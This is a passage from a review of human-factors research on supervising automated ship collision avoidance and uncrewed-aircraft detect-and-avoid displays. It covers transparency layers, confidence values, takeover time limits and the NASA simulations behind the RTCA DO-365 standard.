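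This produces three layers, which can be called the decision, analysis and detection layers. Carrying out the manoeuvre has no layer because, in the model, the system processes no further information at that stage. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) treats the decisions and planned action as the minimum a supervisor needs, with the other layers as additions.

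Starting with the system's decision saves the navigator time, because comparing the planned track with the traffic on the radar takes only a glance. Checking every detected object takes longer and is unnecessary whenever the system is right.

The disadvantage is that a supervisor who sees a sensible plan may never open the detection layer, even when the system has missed a fishing boat. A supervisor who started with the detected objects would have a better chance of noticing the omission, but would have to check them in every encounter. Working backwards from the plan therefore suits a supervisor who is short of time better than one whose main worry is the sensors. Van de Merwe and colleagues offer this order as a plausible starting point and do not claim to have shown that it is the best.

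Van de Merwe and colleagues also write that the amount and type of information needed may depend on the type of situation, the degree of human oversight, the complexity and the time available to intervene. Separate layers let a designer adjust the display to these conditions. For example, a supervisor with 2 minutes to intervene might see only the decision, while one with 15 minutes might see every layer. But they do not specify which layers suit which conditions, so a designer would still have to find that out.

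### A head-on meeting, layer by layer

Their worked example is a radar screen with the supervised ship in the centre and another ship approaching head-on.

The decision layer draws the supervised ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three 6-minute steps. The letters "GW" mark a plan to give way. A panel on the left lists the current and next actions, including speed. The supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

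With this much information, a supervisor could catch a turn to the wrong side, a failure to act or a track that runs into other traffic visible on the radar. The supervisor could also question the size of the turn, because the COLREGs call for a change of course large enough for the other ship to notice readily, and 12 degrees might be too small. But this layer gives no reasons, so a 12-degree turn to avoid a real ship looks the same as one to avoid a false echo.

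The analysis layer adds the reasons. It colours the approaching ship red because the predicted passing distance is below the system's minimum, and another ship orange because the system has to take it into account during the manoeuvre. Labels next to the ships give the encounter and vessel types, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. A marking around the supervised ship shows where it could go within 6 minutes. Tables list details of the other ships and the factors used to set a safe speed.

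This layer could expose errors such as a misclassified encounter. Suppose the other ship is a few degrees to port of dead ahead. If the system classes this as a crossing, it will hold its course, because a ship crossing from port has to give way. But the COLREGs require a navigator who is in doubt to assume that the ships are meeting head-on, and so to turn. The decision layer would already show that the ship was not going to turn. The label "crossing" would show why, so the supervisor would not lose time suspecting the radar.

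A wrong vessel type can do similar harm. If a boat fishing on the port side is labelled "MV", the system may plan for it to give way even though the rules give it priority. A supervisor could also notice that a ship close to the planned track has no colour, which suggests that the system has left it out of the plan.

The same layer can stop a supervisor from intervening wrongly. A 12-degree turn may look too small until the marking around the ship shows that a buoy blocks any larger turn. A supervisor who saw only the decision might order a 30-degree turn and steer the ship towards the buoy.

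The detection layer circles every detected target in green, gives each an initial classification, and lists the status of the sensors. If a radar echo has no circle, the system may have missed an object. If a circle appears where the supervisor can see only open water, the system may be about to avoid something that isn't there. The sensor list could show that the AIS receiver has failed, in which case the system may have less information than usual about the types of ships around it.

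A boat that returns no radar echo does not appear even with all three layers open. A supervisor ashore cannot look out of a window to spot it and would need another source of information, such as a camera.

Two navigators with active licences, one with 5 years' experience and the other with 19, reviewed the layers in a workshop. They looked at five situations, including the head-on meeting, a crossing in which the ship slowed down without turning, and the overtaking of a slower ship near a harbour. For each one, they described aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers wanted to hear how the navigators thought the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves, and used the comments to improve the final version. A review by two navigators can reveal confusing symbols, but it is too small to establish that supervisors in general will read the screen correctly.

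The team also built 70 traffic situations for an experiment to test the layers. A navigator with five years' experience created them in a desktop simulator, and two others reviewed them over a day and a half. The reviewers identified the type of encounter and the ship's duty in each situation, and rated how realistic, complex and likely it was. The team then discussed any differences between what it had intended and what the reviewers saw.

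A situation counted as complex only if something, such as a buoy or another ship, limited the manoeuvres the supervised ship could make to avoid a collision. The situations also varied in the type of encounter, the amount of traffic and the nearness of land, and 12 of the 70 involved no collision risk.

To keep the variation manageable, the team left out bad weather, technical failures, the risk of running aground and conflicts with more than one ship at a time. If no sensor fails and no fog or heavy rain degrades the radar, the detection layer has few errors to reveal, so it may look less useful in a test than it would be at sea.

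### What navigators say they want

Seafarers who have tried decision aids, or seen examples of them, give another view of what a display should contain. The Finnish company Wärtsilä developed one such aid, Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM). It suggests changes of course or speed based on the COLREGs and expected passing distances, and assumes that other ships will keep straight on. In a simulator trial, 19 Swedish seafarers, including 7 fourth-year students, sailed three-ship scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without. The participants made all the decisions themselves.

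The researchers set AIM's limits at a passing distance of half a nautical mile and a time to closest approach of 20 to 24 minutes. At a closing speed of 30 knots, suggestions could appear while the ships were still 10 to 12 nautical miles apart. The participants therefore had far more time to consider the advice than in the laboratory tasks.

They most valued a function that played the planned manoeuvre forward on the chart, so that they could see how the situation might develop and when to return to their route. The decision layer's 18-minute track partly meets this need. When Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) asked people about different transparency layers in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, participants also preferred the ones that helped them foresee what would happen next.

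The Swedish participants also wanted to know how and why AIM arrived at its suggestions, and several called it a black box. They argued for more explanation even though they understood that it could overload them. But they also praised AIM for being simple to use, and some opposed adding more systems or screens to the bridge. A display that adds its layers to the existing radar picture might satisfy both wishes if navigators can hide the layers they do not need.

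Some of their requests went beyond the system's own reasoning. They wanted to see the whole traffic situation, including how other ships might interact, and some suggested that ships should share their planned routes. Making AIM more transparent could not have met these requests, because AIM did not have the information.

The participants' opinions of AIM depended strongly on whether it agreed with their own plans. They quickly dismissed it if its early suggestions differed from what they intended, but were more tolerant of later differences if the early suggestions matched. This is a poor way to decide when to rely on a system, because agreement in an easy encounter is weak evidence of how it will perform in a hard one. Showing the reasons for a suggestion would at least let a navigator judge each disagreement on its merits.

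The trial took place in calm weather and good visibility, and all the participants were Swedish men, so their views may not represent those of seafarers elsewhere.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak, van Rooy and Saroukanoff, 2026), a later survey, reached more people but gave them less to react to. It collected 66 complete responses from students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of two traffic situations, a clear one and a crowded one with several more ships, a fishing boat and a buoy. They described what they would do, then saw the decision of a "maritime assistant" with scores for how much rudder and speed had influenced it. There was no working assistant, and the researchers had prepared its output in advance.

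Respondents were open to the assistant but cautious. They tended to disagree that it was unreliable or suspicious, but were neutral about statements expressing trust in it. Their trust did not differ significantly between the two situations or between age groups.

Most respondents found the output easy to understand but disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. The assistant was always right, and the respondents' own answers generally matched the correct ones, so they had little reason to change their minds. Their responses therefore do not show that they would resist bad advice. The ratings of the explanations are also hard to interpret, because Jirak and colleagues found that their questions measured at least three different things.

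In their written comments, respondents thought the assistant could save time, improve situation awareness and give young officers confidence. They also worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic. Others mentioned information overload, distraction and more alarms on the bridge. Some doubted that the assistant could handle a series of connected encounters, and van de Merwe and colleagues' 70 situations do not include any such series.

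Respondents raised several concerns about the data going into the system, including faulty sensors, jamming of satellite navigation and spoofing, in which false signals make a ship calculate the wrong position. These concerns belong to the detection layer, which van de Merwe and colleagues show last. Even a list of sensor statuses might not reveal spoofing, because the receiver would appear to work normally. The supervisor would need to see that two sources disagree, for instance that the radar puts the coastline half a mile from where the satellite position implies. The display could keep the decision first without hiding such problems by showing a sensor warning in every layer and leaving the full sensor list in the detection layer.

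The survey cannot show which layer seafarers would choose, because its explanations gave scores for rudder and speed but not which ship posed the risk, which rule applied or what the sensors had detected. Participants in both studies were also judging a system that gave them advice. They had formed their own plan before they looked at the system's plan, and could use its reasons to settle a disagreement. Someone ashore who supervises a ship that steers itself may have no plan to compare with the system's when the ship begins to turn.

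## Ship collision avoidance: tests with navigators

To find out whether a display helps seafarers understand what the ship is doing, researchers have to question them about a traffic situation, time their answers or make them take control. Seafarers' opinions of the display do not show whether it helps them understand.

The team that designed the decision, analysis and detection layers finished its project with a test of this kind. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings.

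### Better understanding, at a cost in time

The researchers created 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity and used displays with four levels of transparency. The displays differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions and planned actions, its reasoning and the input it had used. The researchers measured the navigators' situation awareness, their mental workload and how long they took to understand what the system had decided and planned.

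The navigators' situation awareness improved as transparency increased, and their mental workload did not rise. This result is more encouraging than the mixed findings on workload in the earlier review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe and colleagues, and it comes from people who do the job. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning.

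A navigator can read a planned track without reading the reasons for it, so the delay needs explaining. A careful navigator may look through all the coloured ships, labels and tables before feeling sure of having understood the plan. All this information may also clutter the screen and make the track harder to pick out. The remedy depends on the cause. A designer can reduce clutter by rearranging the screen or letting navigators hide a layer, but the time a navigator spends reading the reasons is probably also what improves their understanding.

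The extra time may help explain why workload did not rise. People who can read at their own pace can take in more without working harder at any one moment. Under a strict deadline, they would have to read faster or skip part of the display, so the workload finding may not hold in an emergency.

By contrast, people using Tatasciore and colleagues' fuller display made correct decisions faster, probably because it saved them mental arithmetic. Once the planned track is on the screen, a navigator who only wants to know what the ship will do next has no such arithmetic to do, so showing the system's reasons mostly adds reading.

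The delay may matter little to a navigator who has many minutes to intervene, but van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful when applying transparency to time-critical tasks.

### Why complexity did less harm to one kind of awareness

Complex traffic lowered navigators' situation awareness, increased their workload and lengthened the time they needed to comprehend the situation, whichever display they used. One would expect this if the difficulty lies in the traffic itself, because even with a clear display the navigator still has to notice each buoy and ship and consider where it will be in a few minutes.

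Level 2 awareness, which here meant understanding the system's reasoning, was the exception. Greater transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on this understanding, so navigators understood the reasoning well even in complex traffic.

Explanations probably help most in complex situations because the system's reasons are harder to guess there. In open water with one other ship, a navigator who sees a 12-degree turn to starboard can easily tell what it is for. With a buoy and a third ship nearby, the same turn could have several purposes, and the navigator would have to check each against the traffic. A display that marks the ship to be avoided and the buoy that limits the turn removes most of this work.

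To illustrate the pattern with invented scores, suppose that navigators who see only the decision correctly answer 80 percent of questions about the system's reasoning in simple traffic and 60 percent in complex traffic. With the reasons on the screen, they answer 86 and 85 percent correctly. Transparency has then cut the gap between simple and complex traffic from 20 percentage points to 1. Tatasciore and Loft did not find that transparency offset time pressure in this way.

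The way the experiment defined level 2 awareness limits this finding. If a navigator is asked why the system is turning and the display gives the reason, a correct answer shows that the navigator found and understood the reason, but not that they would have noticed if it was wrong.

The team also left technical failures out of the traffic situations it prepared, and the navigators' task was to interpret the system's plans. Van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision. The experiment supports calling it a prerequisite, since a person can hardly correct a plan they do not understand. It does not show whether a navigator who understands the plan would correct it in time.

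### Layers that people liked

A related group of researchers, which included van de Merwe, built its own transparency layers and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. This work followed an experiment in which Madsen and co-workers showed seven final-year deck-officer students a proposed route on a second electronic chart, with no explanation. They wanted to see whether the traffic situation alone would make the system's suggestion understandable.

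The later layers added labels, diagrams and simulations. Madsen and colleagues measured their effect with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers using this technique typically freeze a simulation, hide the screens and ask participants what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. They can check the answers against the simulation, which makes the answers more trustworthy than self-ratings.

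Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness, but the layers did not improve awareness uniformly across the three levels. A designer could not have judged from satisfaction ratings alone how well the display helped participants understand the situation.

Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A navigator who checks a good plan and lets it run has made the right decision, which may even be what the automation is for, so this passivity is not necessarily over-reliance.

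The layers that participants liked best could discourage checking. A simulation showing both ships passing safely addresses a navigator's main worry, but it would look just as safe if the system had missed an object. Navigators who first had to form their own view of the traffic might notice the missing object, but this would take longer and lose some of the system's benefit. The drift towards passive decisions is a reason to test whether this extra step is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that it is.

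### A confidence value in place of an explanation

A percentage next to the system's advice is quicker to read than the reasons for that advice. If it helped navigators as much as the reasons do, a designer could use it instead and avoid the delay that van de Merwe and colleagues found.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tested confidence values with a simplified collision-avoidance task in *When Transparency Fails* (2022) and published the results again, with further analyses, in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025). The 56 participants were psychology students rather than navigators, and took part online for about 45 minutes.

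Each student controlled one of two ships on a screen. An aid called Caskade advised turning left, turning right or staying on course, based on the passing distance, the efficiency of the manoeuvre and the collision rules. The student could follow the advice or do something else, and received a score afterwards. Half the students also saw Caskade's confidence level for its advice.

Of the 40 situations, 32 called for a turn, and Caskade recommended the wrong direction in 8 of these. The researchers made errors more common where left and right turns would give similar passing distances, and gave these situations lower confidence values. The table covers the 32 situations that called for a turn. Its last column averages across the students who saw the confidence values and those who did not.

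| Difficulty | Situations | Confidence shown | Caskade was right | Students followed its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

Students who saw the values turned as advised 75.3 percent of the time, and the others 72.2 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and in a further test the data were about three times as likely if the values had no effect as if they had one. The values did not significantly change passing distances or ratings of trust either.

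When Caskade was wrong, students with the values followed it 60.6 percent of the time and students without them 51.3 percent. This difference could also be due to chance, but there is no sign that the values helped students catch errors.

Students in both groups followed Caskade's advice less often when it was wrong than when it was right, and less often in difficult situations than in easy ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on Caskade more when the problem was harder. They suggest that the students learned from their scores that Caskade made mistakes in difficult situations, and trusted it less there. Supervisors at sea rarely get such prompt feedback, because they seldom find out what would have happened if they had acted differently.

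### What the percentage leaves out

Caskade's confidence values may have been part of the problem. In the easy situations its advice was always right, but it showed at most 80 percent confidence. In the difficult ones its advice was right 59 percent of the time, but it showed at least 65 percent. Confidence was correctly higher in the easy situations, but it differed by at most 15 percentage points, while accuracy differed by 41. A student who saw "78 percent" could not have known from it that the advice was certain to be right.

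More accurate numbers might not have changed the best decision. With only two directions to choose from, advice that is right 59 percent of the time is better than its opposite. A student with no opinion about the turn should therefore follow Caskade at every confidence level in the table.

A person who does have an opinion must weigh it against the aid's. Let p be the chance that the aid is right and q the chance that the person is right, and assume that their errors are independent. If they disagree about which of two turns is better, the odds that the aid is right are:

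p(1 − q) : q(1 − p)

These odds favour the aid whenever p is larger than q. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time should overrule an aid that is right 67 percent of the time, but give way to one that is right 77 percent of the time. To use the value this way, people would have to know how good their own judgement was in that situation. Their judgement would probably be worse in the difficult cases, as the aid's was.

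A supervisor on a ship wants to know, more specifically, whether this turn is safe and, if it isn't, what is wrong with it. "68 percent" does not identify a ship, rule or sensor to check, just as the confidence labels in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment did not identify an error. It also takes no account of a boat that the system has missed.

A confidence value could still help someone supervising several ships decide which one to look at first. For that purpose, it only has to rank the ships correctly. The experiment did not test this use, because each student controlled one ship and had to respond to every piece of advice.

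The lack of an effect on safety is harder to interpret than the lack of an effect on compliance. When Caskade was wrong, students who rejected its advice passed about 21 pixels from the other ship on average, while those who accepted it passed at 56 to 58 pixels. If rejecting wrong advice brought the ships closer together, the wrong advice cannot simply have been the more dangerous option. This may be partly because Caskade's score also included efficiency and the collision rules. Whatever the reason, passing distance in this task is a poor measure of whether people would avert a real danger.

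Pharmer and colleagues had more success giving people information before the task. In another experiment, they told 72 students that Caskade took the collision rules into account. When it correctly advised a left turn, which the rules usually discourage, the students complied 61 percent of the time. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48 percent in an earlier study, in which the aid did not take the rules into account.

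That comparison is uncertain, because the paper also gives the earlier figure as 63 percent, perhaps for a different set of trials, and because the researchers had changed the aid's method as well as the instructions. Still, explaining a system's general logic in advance has the advantage of taking no time when a decision is needed.

Pharmer and colleagues suggest that the display show the predicted outcome of a manoeuvre or compare the passing distances of different manoeuvres. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) similarly explain a manoeuvre by contrasting it with another.

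### Taking control within 20 or 60 seconds

Supervisors may have to take over as well as understand a display. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, a simulator study at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise ships remotely and intervene twice.

The first intervention was a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the participant. The second was a takeover, in which the participant had to detect the event and take control without being asked. The researchers varied five conditions.

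| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | An effect on boredom, but only minor effects on performance |
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group excelled over the other |

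The time limits were short for a ship. Two ships closing at 30 knots cover half a nautical mile in 60 seconds and about 300 metres in 20. That might be enough room for a small ferry in a harbour, but many large cargo ships would have to act far earlier. By Rødseth and colleagues' rough estimates, 20 seconds would be too short even for a crew member who is awake but busy with something else.

It is not yet known how long people need to take over control of a large ship. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, approaches the question through expert judgement. The NTNU experiment adds direct evidence that people perform worse when they have less time, but it compared only 20 and 60 seconds, so it cannot show the safe minimum. People might do better still with 180 seconds.

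The number of ships per operator is already a practical issue. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a project that won approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025, expanded to two vessels per operator in October and began a trial with three in February 2026. Performance in the simulator fell at three ships. A real operations centre can leave longer to respond or call in a colleague, so this result does not make three-ship supervision unsafe, but an operator of three ships may need more warning than an operator of one.

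Veitch and colleagues compared people who had a decision support system with people who did not, not different amounts of explanation. A system that helps someone choose a manoeuvre could be valuable with 20 seconds to intervene even if it gives no reasons. The benefit they found therefore does not conflict with van de Merwe and colleagues' finding that reasons take longer to comprehend.

The small effect of monitoring time may not hold in practice. The longest period in the experiment was 30 minutes, when vigilance may only be starting to decline, while a traditional watch on a ship lasts four hours. The participants also knew they were in an experiment and could reasonably expect something to happen.

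It is less certain than the table implies that gamers and navigators did equally well. *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), an earlier account of the same experiment, reported that background affected performance in combination with the number of ships and with decision support, and that gamers did better. It also reported that monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure.

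The size of the experiment may help explain why such findings did not carry over from one account to the other. Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants. If the researchers divided them evenly, 16 people had 20 seconds and 16 had 60. Splitting them by two conditions leaves only 8 people in each group, so a few unusual performances could change the result. The effects of time, number of ships and decision support appear in both accounts and are more dependable.

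### Supervising a system that is wrong

The NTNU takeover comes closest to the case that worries designers most, in which the automation misses a danger and raises no alarm. Participants had to notice the event unaided and act before a deadline. However, they all did the handover first, so they had already dealt with one emergency and had reason to watch for another. This made them better prepared than a supervisor who has watched the system turn correctly five hundred times.

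Caskade also made mistakes, and its users had little time. In the experiment with 72 students, whose task was almost the same, participants had 8 seconds after each recommendation to pause the simulation and enter a turn. But they knew each time that advice was coming. They were approving proposals rather than watching a ship that steered itself, and the only explanation on the screen was a percentage.

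Van de Merwe and colleagues gave trained navigators much richer information, but measured how well and how quickly they understood it, not how many faults they caught. Their experiment is good evidence for showing reasons to a navigator who has minutes to read them. It cannot show whether the reasons would help or mislead when the plan is wrong. If the system labels a ship "crossing" when it is really approaching head-on, the label gives an alert navigator a clue to the mistake, but it could make holding course look correct under the rules to a navigator who has slipped into passive decisions.

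## Uncrewed aircraft: setting a display standard for a remote pilot

The pilot of a large uncrewed aircraft sits at a control station on the ground with, at best, a narrow view from a camera in the aircraft's nose. Unlike a ship's navigator, the pilot can't check a doubtful display by looking out of the window. US flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, so a detect-and-avoid system has to make up for what the remote pilot can't see. Its sensors find nearby traffic, its software predicts conflicts, and its display helps the pilot choose how to avoid them.

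Unlike the ships in van de Merwe's studies, the aircraft does not start an avoiding turn by itself. Fern, Rorie and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the first US standard assumed the pilot would carry out each manoeuvre personally. The pilot therefore needs help making a decision, rather than an account of one the system has already made. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, ran a series of simulations to find the minimum help a display must give.

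### Turning sight into numbers

The rules tell pilots to stay "well clear" of each other but, like the COLREGs, give no number that software could use. *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear* (Santiago and Mueller, 2015) explains that the separation should be large enough not to set off collision warnings in other aircraft or worry their pilots and controllers, but small enough to avoid long detours that disrupt traffic.

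Distance alone is a poor measure, because two aircraft 2 miles apart may be seconds or many minutes from meeting. The definition that the standards committee settled on, given by Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, therefore includes a time. Let r be the distance between the aircraft and s the speed at which it is shrinking. Then:

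modified tau: τ = (r² − D²) / (r × s), where D = 4,000 feet

τ approximates the time left until the aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other. They are no longer well clear when τ is below 35 seconds, the predicted horizontal miss distance is below 4,000 feet and the vertical separation is below 450 feet at the same time.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying north at 150 knots, and a crewed aircraft at the same altitude is approaching from the right, flying west at 200 knots. If they are on a collision course, they close at 250 knots, or about 420 feet a second. They lose well clear when they are 2.6 nautical miles apart, about 37 seconds before they would collide. A loss of well clear is therefore an early failure rather than a near miss, and it leaves some time for a last-resort manoeuvre.

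### One crossing on three displays

*NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Shively and Fern, 2016), a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes informative, suggestive and directive displays. In the crossing above, the aircraft are at 12,000 feet and a little over 6 nautical miles apart 90 seconds before the collision.

An informative display shows the other aircraft as a symbol ahead and to the right, with its altitude, speed and direction, and a colour for the level of threat. The pilot has to work out which turn would pass it safely, which is hard to do by eye because the answer depends on both aircraft's speeds.

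A suggestive display adds a range of possible manoeuvres. Assuming the aircraft could turn instantly, a coloured band on the compass ring around the pilot's own aircraft would cover headings within about 20 degrees of north. A second band on an altitude scale would cover altitudes within 450 feet of 12,000 feet. The pilot can see at once that turning 25 degrees to either side would work, as would climbing or descending 500 feet.

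A directive display gives one manoeuvre, such as "Fly heading 025". The pilot has only to decide whether to do it.

### Three rounds of simulation

In NASA's main simulations, military pilots flew an uncrewed aircraft through busy Californian airspace while another participant played the air traffic controller. The script steered other aircraft into conflict with theirs about eight times per flight. In the first two rounds, the pilots also answered messages about matters such as fuel and dealt with equipment faults, so they could not watch the traffic constantly.

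Fern and colleagues ran the first round with 12 pilots. A basic display showed the position, height, movement and alert level of each aircraft. An advanced display added the predicted closest point of approach, a countdown to it, a tool for testing headings and altitudes, and a single recommended manoeuvre. Each display appeared either on its own screen or on the pilot's main map.

From the first alert, pilots took an average of 42 seconds to send their final manoeuvre with the basic displays and 34 seconds with the advanced ones. The paper also gives the gain as 13.79 seconds, but its averages differ by only 7.79 seconds. Pilots saved time when choosing and entering a manoeuvre, which took 13 seconds instead of 22. The extra information did not make them start responding significantly sooner.

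Santiago and Mueller counted 45 percent fewer losses of well clear with the advanced displays, though the number varied so much between flights that the difference could be due to chance. Late warnings had a clearer effect. When the first alert came less than 15 seconds before the predicted loss, pilots failed to prevent it in 16 of 18 encounters. Even when they prevented a loss, pilots typically took 16 seconds to choose and send a manoeuvre without asking the controller, and 27 seconds when they got permission first.

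The advanced display had combined several aids, so the researchers designed the second round to separate their effects. They dropped the separate screen and gave nine pilots four versions of the integrated display: information only, information with the testing tool, information with the recommendation, and all three together. They also added aircraft without transponders, the devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. The simulated radar could detect these aircraft only within 6 nautical miles.

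*The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* (Rorie and Fern, 2015) traced the benefit to the recommendation, which cut the time pilots spent entering a manoeuvre by 46 to 70 percent. With only the testing tool, pilots took longer over this step than with no guidance, because they spent time trying out headings. Losses of well clear were 2.5 times as common without the recommendation as with the full set of aids, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

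Part of the gain came mainly from easier data entry rather than from the information displayed. The system entered its recommended heading into the autopilot window, so a pilot who agreed only had to send it, and pilots agreed 70 percent of the time. A minimum standard was unlikely to require this automatic entry, so the researchers removed it for the third round. They also replaced the single recommendation with bands.

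The third round, with sixteen pilots, compared two kinds of band with the testing tool (now called the vector planner) and with information alone. The table shows the share of predicted losses of well clear that actually happened. Mueller and colleagues counted only the losses for which they considered the pilot responsible. Shively and Fern's figures are lower but rank the displays in the same order.

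| Display | Guidance | Mueller and colleagues | Shively and Fern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | None | Just under 20% | 9% |
| Vector planner | An arrow that the pilot rotates, which changes colour with the threat on each heading | About 10% | 4% |
| Stratway+ | Bands in a single colour over unsafe headings and altitudes | 6% | 3% |
| Omni Bands | Bands whose colour and pattern show the severity of the threat | 4% | 0% |

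This time, pilots had significantly fewer losses with either band display than with the information-only display. The two band displays did not differ significantly from each other.

Comparing the vector planner with Omni Bands is especially useful because both used the same algorithm. The pilot could find the same safe headings with either, but had to search for them with the planner. The difference in losses between the two fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that always showing information can help more than making it available on request, provided that it is quick to read.

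### Why the bands helped

Bands let pilots prepare a turn before the alert, because pilots could watch a red band grow towards the current heading as another aircraft approached. With less than 10 seconds of warning, 73 percent of encounters with the information-only display became losses, compared with 45 percent for the other three displays combined.

The bands also helped at the end of an encounter. Some pilots avoided the other aircraft but then turned back to their route too soon, which put the two aircraft in conflict again. A band that still covers the route shows the pilot that it is too soon to turn back.

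Pilots without guidance did badly even when they had plenty of time. With 70 to 80 seconds of warning, they lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for pilots with the other displays. Extra time did not help pilots who chose a poor manoeuvre or returned too early. Conversely, in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, a better display had not removed the harm done by a short deadline.

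The simulations did not test a pilot's vigilance on a long, uneventful mission, because each flight included half a dozen or more conflicts. NASA also never compared bands with a single recommendation in the same main simulation. Comparing results from different rounds is unsafe because response times fell by half between the first and second, probably helped by better alerts and simpler training. In a separate US Air Force study that Shively and Fern cite, pilots responded faster with bands than with either an informative or a directive display, but the differences were not significant. The evidence that bands are better than plain traffic information is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are better than a single recommendation.

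### From response times to a standard

RTCA, a US body in which industry and government agree on technical standards for aviation, published the first edition of its detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365, in 2017. The NASA team had given RTCA's committee a time budget as well as a choice of display. Shively and Fern work backwards from the collision. The aircraft stops being well clear about 35 seconds before it. Before that point, the aircraft needs about 30 seconds to manoeuvre, the pilot needs about 15 to respond, and talking to the controller takes about 10. The system must therefore alert the pilot about 90 seconds before the collision, so it must detect other aircraft at roughly 6 to 8 nautical miles. The time pilots take to read a display and act on it thus helped determine how powerful the radar had to be.

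The alerts follow the same arithmetic. The table shows them as they stood in the 2016 draft of the standard.

| Alert | Lead time before loss of well clear | Spoken message | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 55 seconds | "Traffic, Monitor" | Watches for a change of course |
| Corrective | 55 seconds | "Traffic, Avoid" | Agrees a manoeuvre with the controller |
| Warning | 25 seconds | "Traffic, Maneuver Now" | Manoeuvres at once and tells the controller afterwards |

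The corrective alert's 55 seconds equal the sum of the 30, 15 and 10 seconds in the budget. The warning's 25 seconds leave only 10 for the aircraft after a 15-second response, which is less than the budget allows. A warning therefore works best as a second reminder. If it is the first alert the pilot gets, because the other aircraft turned suddenly or the radar found it late, a slow aircraft may lose well clear even if its pilot does everything right.

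Each alert level includes a two- or three-word instruction about time and authority. *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* (Monk, Fern and colleagues, 2018) describes the two highest levels as showing how soon the pilot must act. The pilot does not have to work out from the traffic symbols whether there is still time to call the controller.

Shively and Fern list bands as the standard's minimum form of guidance, along with basic information about each aircraft. In the third simulation, bands appeared automatically whenever the software predicted a conflict at the preventive level or above. The standard also had to cover cases in which no heading or altitude would keep the aircraft well clear. In those cases, Stratway+ used green bands to mark the quickest way to regain well clear. The committee let manufacturers put all this on a separate screen because the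 simulations had not shown that a separate screen was significantly worse.

Some committee members worried about equipment that would help a pilot regain well clear but had no explicit collision-avoidance function, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec's entry for the latest revision, DO-365C. They also noted that they had no formal safety analysis to guide them, and the FAA set up a panel to examine the risks.

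Later revisions expanded the standard, and a 2020 edition of RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* ran to 938 pages. According to RTCA, revision DO-365B covers flights near airports and adds a class of equipment built around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system designed for uncrewed aircraft. It also extends a separate definition of well clear for aircraft without transponders to every class of equipment. NASA researchers studying small, low-powered sensors have used a cylinder extending 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet above and below the aircraft. A smaller zone lets a short-range radar give useful warning, but allows aircraft to pass closer together.

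Small commercial drones that fly low and out of their operator's sight will probably come under another US rule, Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that these drones would have to be able to detect and avoid traffic, but would often have the right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Exceptions would apply near airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The proposal would therefore shift responsibility towards the crewed aircraft where a drone operator's display is most likely to be missing something. More than half of the first round of comments concerned these right-of-way rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA asked for more comments in early 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December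 Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the legal deadline for the final rule as 7 December 2026.

### What a band leaves out

Van de Merwe's layers explain why a ship is turning, whereas a band shows only which actions are safe. It leaves the choice to the pilot, who may know about a storm or a controller's wishes that the software has not taken into account. The pilot also doesn't have to work out the geometry or read the software's calculation of it, which probably explains how the bands could add information and still shorten response times.

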